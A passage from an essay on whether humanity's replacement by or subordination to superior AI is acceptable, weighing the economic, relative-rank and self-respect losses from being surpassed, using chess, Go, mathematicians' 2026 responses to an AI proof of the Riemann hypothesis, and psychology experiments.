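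With a sample of this size, chance might shift each figure by about two points, so the majorities against machine rule are real. Only a minority, though, wants to rule out superintelligent agents altogether. Respondents were not asked whether AI may replace humanity. People who refuse to live under a superintelligence would presumably also refuse to let one replace humanity, but that is an inference from one country's responses.

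A majority can be wrong to deny rights to others. Most Americans once opposed marriage between black and white people, and the 72 per cent who oppose legal rights for AI have not shown that no machine could deserve them. But a person who refuses to give up her own life is in a different position, because her refusal counts even if she is wrong about the machines' moral status.

Successionists might argue that a good enough outcome justifies overriding someone's refusal to be replaced, as governments override a farmer's refusal when they take his field for a railway. But governments can pay the farmer, and he can use the railway. Replacement can't compensate people, because they won't be there to receive anything. Successionists might appeal instead to the common view, which McMahan described, that it can be permissible to kill one innocent person to save enough others, and say that trillions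 of happy machines are enough. But the others in such cases are people who will otherwise die, whereas machines that nobody builds do not die. For the machines to count in the same way, successionists must hold that failing to create a happy being is about as bad as killing one. This would mean that every couple who stopped at two children had done something terrible, and few successionists live as though they believe it.

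Some strict utilitarians would accept even that. But people who wanted to replace one population with another have reasoned in the same way. If a government proposed to replace the Portuguese with a cleverer and kinder people, others would reject the plan without asking for evidence about the newcomers' happiness. It is hard to see why replacing all of humanity would be more acceptable.

Replacement by consent is different. The reader with the superforest imagined a person, decades from now, who finds his own AI so compassionate, wise and poetic that he wants it to continue after him in place of children. The reader asked why this person shouldn't believe this already, if he would later come to believe it correctly and not because the AI had tricked or addicted him. He shouldn't, because he cannot yet tell whether those conditions will hold. If they did, he would wrong nobody by leaving his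 house to a machine, and a great many people might do the same. The family next door who wanted a baby would still be entitled to have one. Protecting them would take more than leaving them alone, because in the free market that Moravec described, a family can be priced out of food and land without anyone using force against it.

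## What happens to people's standing when machines surpass them

Critics and defenders of superior machines disagree about whether being surpassed lowers people's standing at all, partly because "standing" can mean two things. A person's absolute standing is what she has and can do, regardless of what anyone else has, while her relative standing is how she compares with others. A family that machines have outbid for food is worse off by any measure, but it is much less obvious that a chess champion is worse off because a program on her phone can beat her.

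### How a smaller share can leave people richer or poorer

Suppose that people receive 90 per cent of an economy's income and machines receive 10 per cent. Human income then grows by 2 per cent a year and machine income by 20 per cent. If total income starts at 100, it develops like this:

| Year | Human income | Machine income | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 110 | 62 | 64% |
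| 20 | 134 | 383 | 26% |
| 30 | 163 | 2,374 | 6% |

After 30 years people earn about 80 per cent more than at the start, but their share of the total has fallen to about 6 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a defender of the machines can cite the growing income and a critic can cite the shrinking share.

People's income matters more than their share of total income when they buy things that machines can produce in any quantity. If the population stays the same, each person can buy about 80 per cent more medicine, even if the machines are richer. But nobody can make much more land. If people and machines spend the same fraction of their income on it, people can afford about 6 per cent of the land instead of 90 per cent. Families could keep the fields they already owned, but their children would have to bid against the machines for more. Political power also depends on share, because a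 majority requires more than half the votes. If votes were allotted in proportion to income, people would lose their majority in the fourteenth year.

Losing rank is a purely relative loss, but equal dignity, as Leo XIV and most of its other defenders understand it, doesn't depend on comparison. Many of the other losses that critics describe are partly relative and partly absolute. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, which would also leave people short of food and energy. If McMahan's supra-persons existed, people would lose a little protection as well as their rank. In Shulman and Bostrom's discussion of digital minds, the supply of energy is fixed, so as people's share of it shrinks, they also have less in absolute terms.

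Self-respect is harder to classify because it only sometimes depends on being better than others. A gardener may love her roses even if someone else grows better ones, but a sprinter who wants to be the fastest woman alive fails if another woman is faster. Anders had thin evidence that people feel ashamed when they compare themselves with machines, but chess players now have almost thirty years' experience of being surpassed by them.

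### Chess and Go after the machines won

People kept playing chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, which is evidence against the idea that a superior machine makes an activity pointless. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members. Many of them joined because of the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy, so the figure doesn't show that strong programs made chess more attractive, but the game clearly survived them. Prestige at the top is harder to measure. Kasparov and Karpov played for a prize fund of $3 million in 1990, and Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju played for $2.5 million in 2024, which is less even before inflation. Sponsors have many reasons for what they pay, so I would not attribute the drop to computers, but growth in the number of players does not prove that champions have as much prestige as before.

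Some individuals did lose something. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later told the *New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game. Lee retired at 36, when most top professionals are past their best, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. But he had lost to human beings many times and carried on. After AlphaGo, he could no longer hope to be the best player of any kind, and his pleasure in playing apparently depended on that possibility.

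Most professional Go players kept playing after machines surpassed them, and they got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also began to play more moves that were new to the record, and these new moves became better.

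Players presumably learned some of the new moves from the programs, and the measure itself is a machine's evaluation of human play. But a professional who wins more games against the players of 2015 is a stronger player, wherever her ideas came from. Her absolute standing has risen while her relative standing has fallen, just as human income rises and the human share falls in the table.

Other people defended human standing by lowering their opinion of chess. Arbesman, a scientist who writes about technology, recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had believed chess required sophisticated thought, but changed his mind after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov in 1996. Arbesman takes up the writer Brian Christian's suggestion that the history of our sense of self is a series of failed attempts to complete the sentence "The human being is the only animal that ______." Anyone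 whose self-respect depends on completing that sentence will have to keep finding new answers.

### What mathematicians said in 2026

Kit Yates, a British mathematician, suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to the move in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol that astonished experts. Mathematics is a harder test than Go of whether people keep their standing, because spectators want to watch people play, whereas a university or a ministry might in principle want only the theorem.

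*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, said in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he said the best models surpassed him on some tasks. In *The summer AI ate math*, Howlett (2026) reports that many people at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 felt "completely at sea". Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians' experience might be an early warning for many other professions.

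Kevin Buzzard, who teaches mathematicians to use Lean, sorted his colleagues' reactions into the first four stages of grief in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). A PhD student told him they had begun to wonder what the point was after ChatGPT proved, at the first attempt, a lemma they had been stuck on. A postdoc was thinking of leaving research. Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, likewise finds the tone of his colleagues' responses generally positive. It is hard to know how common either mood is, because people who write essays or confide in Buzzard are not a random sample.

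Two mathematicians' accounts of their work distinguish the rewards that depend on being first from those that don't. At about eleven, Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. He failed, but he later understood the topic much better than if a teacher had told him about it. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but that didn't diminish what Gowers learned. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow in India, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that he enjoys discovering an idea even if others already know it, but feels an additional happiness when it seems to be new. If machines reached every result first, mathematicians could still enjoy discovering ideas for themselves, but they would feel that additional happiness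 much less often.

Gowers's group in Cambridge has been studying how people find proofs, so that computers could learn to do the same. Language models now find proofs without that understanding, and Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, admits that the group has lost one of its main motives. He still considers the subject interesting and valuable.

The letter he didn't sign, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), argues that solving problems was only ever a proxy for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published it on 11 September, and within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) explains how the proxy broke down. When proofs were scarce, a mathematician who solved a hard problem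 usually also produced a new technique, trained students in it and gave others something to build on. A machine can produce the proof without these other benefits. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

Sceptics on social media accuse mathematicians of changing what counts as success in their field. The charge is partly unfair, because the mathematician William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that success in mathematics means helping people to think more clearly, and that nobody was trying to meet a quota of theorems. Buzzard cites the essay in his colleagues' defence, but admits that a few years ago many of them would have happily agreed that the biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Gowers objects that many mathematicians, including himself, care first about solving problems and see understanding as the means.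 They lose something real when machines surpass them at it, however the profession describes its goals.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight. On that definition the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved, and mathematicians keep their standing because the machine has not done what they do. Hofstadter argues the same way. It would be clearer to say that the machine's proof is correct and that people do not yet understand it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, replying to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), points out that human mathematicians had already produced arguments too long for one person to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages by many authors. But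 each part had an author who understood it, which was not true of the 17 million lines behind the Riemann proof when they appeared. "We don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, in a remark quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

### Who decides what mathematics is for

Some of the complaints are about authority rather than rank. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) called the new programs "instruments of power" and demanded democratic oversight of the companies that own them. The association's members commit not to publish AI-generated work. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), which urges mathematicians not to use AI at all, put their number at about 700. The AHM statement also said nobody could be fully certain that the proof was correct.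 The Lean community's checks removed that doubt a day later, but they have no bearing on who should control the machines.

In September, OpenAI said it had a large number of significant results from an internal model. A group of senior mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, asked the AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, to release their results responsibly and to help pay for people to understand them. The mathematicians had no power to make the companies comply. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions. Mathematicians had lost some authority over their own subject to the owners of the machines rather than to the machines themselves, as in Kaczynski's second case.

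Others think mathematicians can keep the authority that matters most. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that they can still decide which mathematics is interesting. He complains that asking "What will happen to mathematics?" treats mathematicians as spectators, and urges them to ask what they want to happen. This is sensible because someone still has to choose which theorems a machine should prove, and Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, notes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with massive computing power. But the choice matters less if nobody will pay for the computers it requires, or if AI companies choose different problems.

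András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs. Losing those jobs would be an absolute loss and would leave them worse off than Go players, whom no federation has replaced with programs. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, instead expects a shortage of people for all the jobs that need doing, in mathematics and everywhere else. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, do not expect mathematicians to become obsolete either. They want the profession to prize judgement, explanation and deep understanding above being first to a result and publishing many papers, and to hire people partly based on their talks and discussions.

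It is too early to say who is right about jobs. Universities could pay people to understand mathematics, as they already pay scholars to understand Homer without expecting them to write a better *Iliad*. But they employ far fewer Homer scholars than mathematicians.

### Testing whether authors understand their papers

STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, has already put part of this programme into practice. As Gamburd observed, a published proof is no longer good evidence that its authors understand it, so the conference now has to test for understanding directly.

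Its programme committee gives its reasons in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The committee didn't want speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. For the 2027 conference it therefore adopted these rules as an experiment:

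- Each author may submit at most five papers, and the papers carry their authors' names and are public.
- Every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors, reviewers and committee members may all use language models, and the committee expects them to disclose how.

STOC's call for papers also requires every listed author to be human and holds the authors responsible for what they submit. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. The policy document says that reviewers mainly judge the paper, but the instructions allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

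The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list has 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would total nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Reviewers don't have to watch them, so the requirement may work mostly as a deterrent.

An author who had a machine find a proof and explain every step, and who then recorded a good video, would understand the proof, which is all the committee wants to establish. The rules therefore let people earn credit for understanding and explaining proofs even when machines are better at finding them. They work only for proofs that somebody can understand, so nobody could present one of the unreadable proofs that Gamburd expects, however important the theorem.

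### Experiments on human distinctiveness

Psychologists have tested whether machines threaten people's sense of being special. In two studies, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, showed participants pictures of mechanical robots, humanoids that walked on two legs, and androids that closely resembled people. Participants thought the androids blurred the line between humans and robots most, and this perception accounted for their belief that androids would do more damage to humans and human identity. Nijssen, Damen and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in three further studies. In both papers, participants' responses depended on the robots' appearance, not on how much of a mind they thought the robots had.

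This is a problem for critics who want to use these studies, because a superior machine need not look human. Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016) address the question more directly, because they varied ability as well as appearance. Participants watched a video of either an android or a less humanlike robot, and some were told that such robots could outperform people at various physical and mental tasks. Among those told this, participants who saw the android perceived a greater threat to jobs, safety and human uniqueness than those who saw the other robot, and were less willing to support research on robots. Without the information about ability, the two robots seemed about equally threatening. So superior ability can make a robot seem more threatening, at least when it looks human.

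Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) studied what people do when they feel such a threat, in five experiments with 5,111 participants. They first divided 20 human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and distinctive ones, such as having a personality or beliefs. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Monin teaches, about 800 people in the main test read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships as more essential.

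This result counts against the fear that people will come to see themselves as slow computers. Vallor worried that people would forget about feeling and caring because machines do neither, but these participants valued such things more after reading about AI. Mathematicians responded similarly when they stressed understanding over proof. However, the participants were protecting human uniqueness by retreating to whatever machines could not yet do. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask what will happen as machines take over more of the distinctively human attributes, and whether people will get used to it. The participants also read only a single article about AI, which is weak evidence of how working beside it for years would affect people.

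Newer experiments test how people respond when they are told that AI has done work they care about. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as made by AI. They also thought it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. *When AI Does the Work* (Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment with representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Participants rated slogans for a public health campaign, which were randomly labelled as the work of an AI or a human professional. According to Brookings, they also rated how meaningful the task was, before and after, and could propose their own slogan at the end. Those who thought AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful and put in less voluntary effort.

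The slogans were identical, so a difference in quality cannot explain the effect. People seem to care who did the work as well as how good it is. That supports the critics' claim that machines can make an activity less meaningful, though some participants may have thought that the people behind a campaign that used AI cared less about their audience. The preference for human work also supports Bostrom's example of the promised garden, because it gives people a reason to want a human gardener.

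### Evidence that would favour each side

AlphaGo competed with Lee at Go, not for his salary, his house or his vote. Games can therefore be used to test what being surpassed does to rank and self-respect, but we can learn almost nothing from them about authority. Chess has survived partly because people have authority over it. Federations ban computer assistance in most tournaments and punish players who cheat. If machines ran the federations, or could buy up the tournament halls, human chess would depend on their goodwill. STOC also depends on human authority, since a human committee decides that authors must be human.

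Defenders who say that being surpassed is harmless would gain a good deal of support if people's access to housing, land and energy kept improving for decades while their share of income fell. Income figures alone would not be enough, because incomes can rise while land becomes unaffordable. A fall in human consumption while the economy as a whole grew rapidly would support the critics.

Whether people keep their authority requires a different test. The best evidence for the defenders would be a government that no longer needed most of its citizens' labour or taxes but still handed over power after losing an election. Critics could point to repeated cases in which voters or managers tried and failed to take a decision back from machines, even though the law still allowed them to.

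Researchers could study the effect on self-respect by following the mathematics students of 2026 for ten years. If most stayed in mathematics and found their work as worthwhile as earlier students did, Lee would look like an exception. If they left for reasons like his, even when the pay was good, critics would have shown that losing rank can do harm by itself.

Experiments can't settle whether people have dignity, but researchers can measure whether others respect it. If advances in machines lead people to rank everyone by intelligence, support for the rights of people with severe cognitive disabilities should fall as the machines improve. Santoro and Monin's results give some reason to expect the reverse, since their participants came to care more about personality and relationships. But those participants rated attributes on a list, and how people treat a neighbour with dementia would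 be much better evidence.
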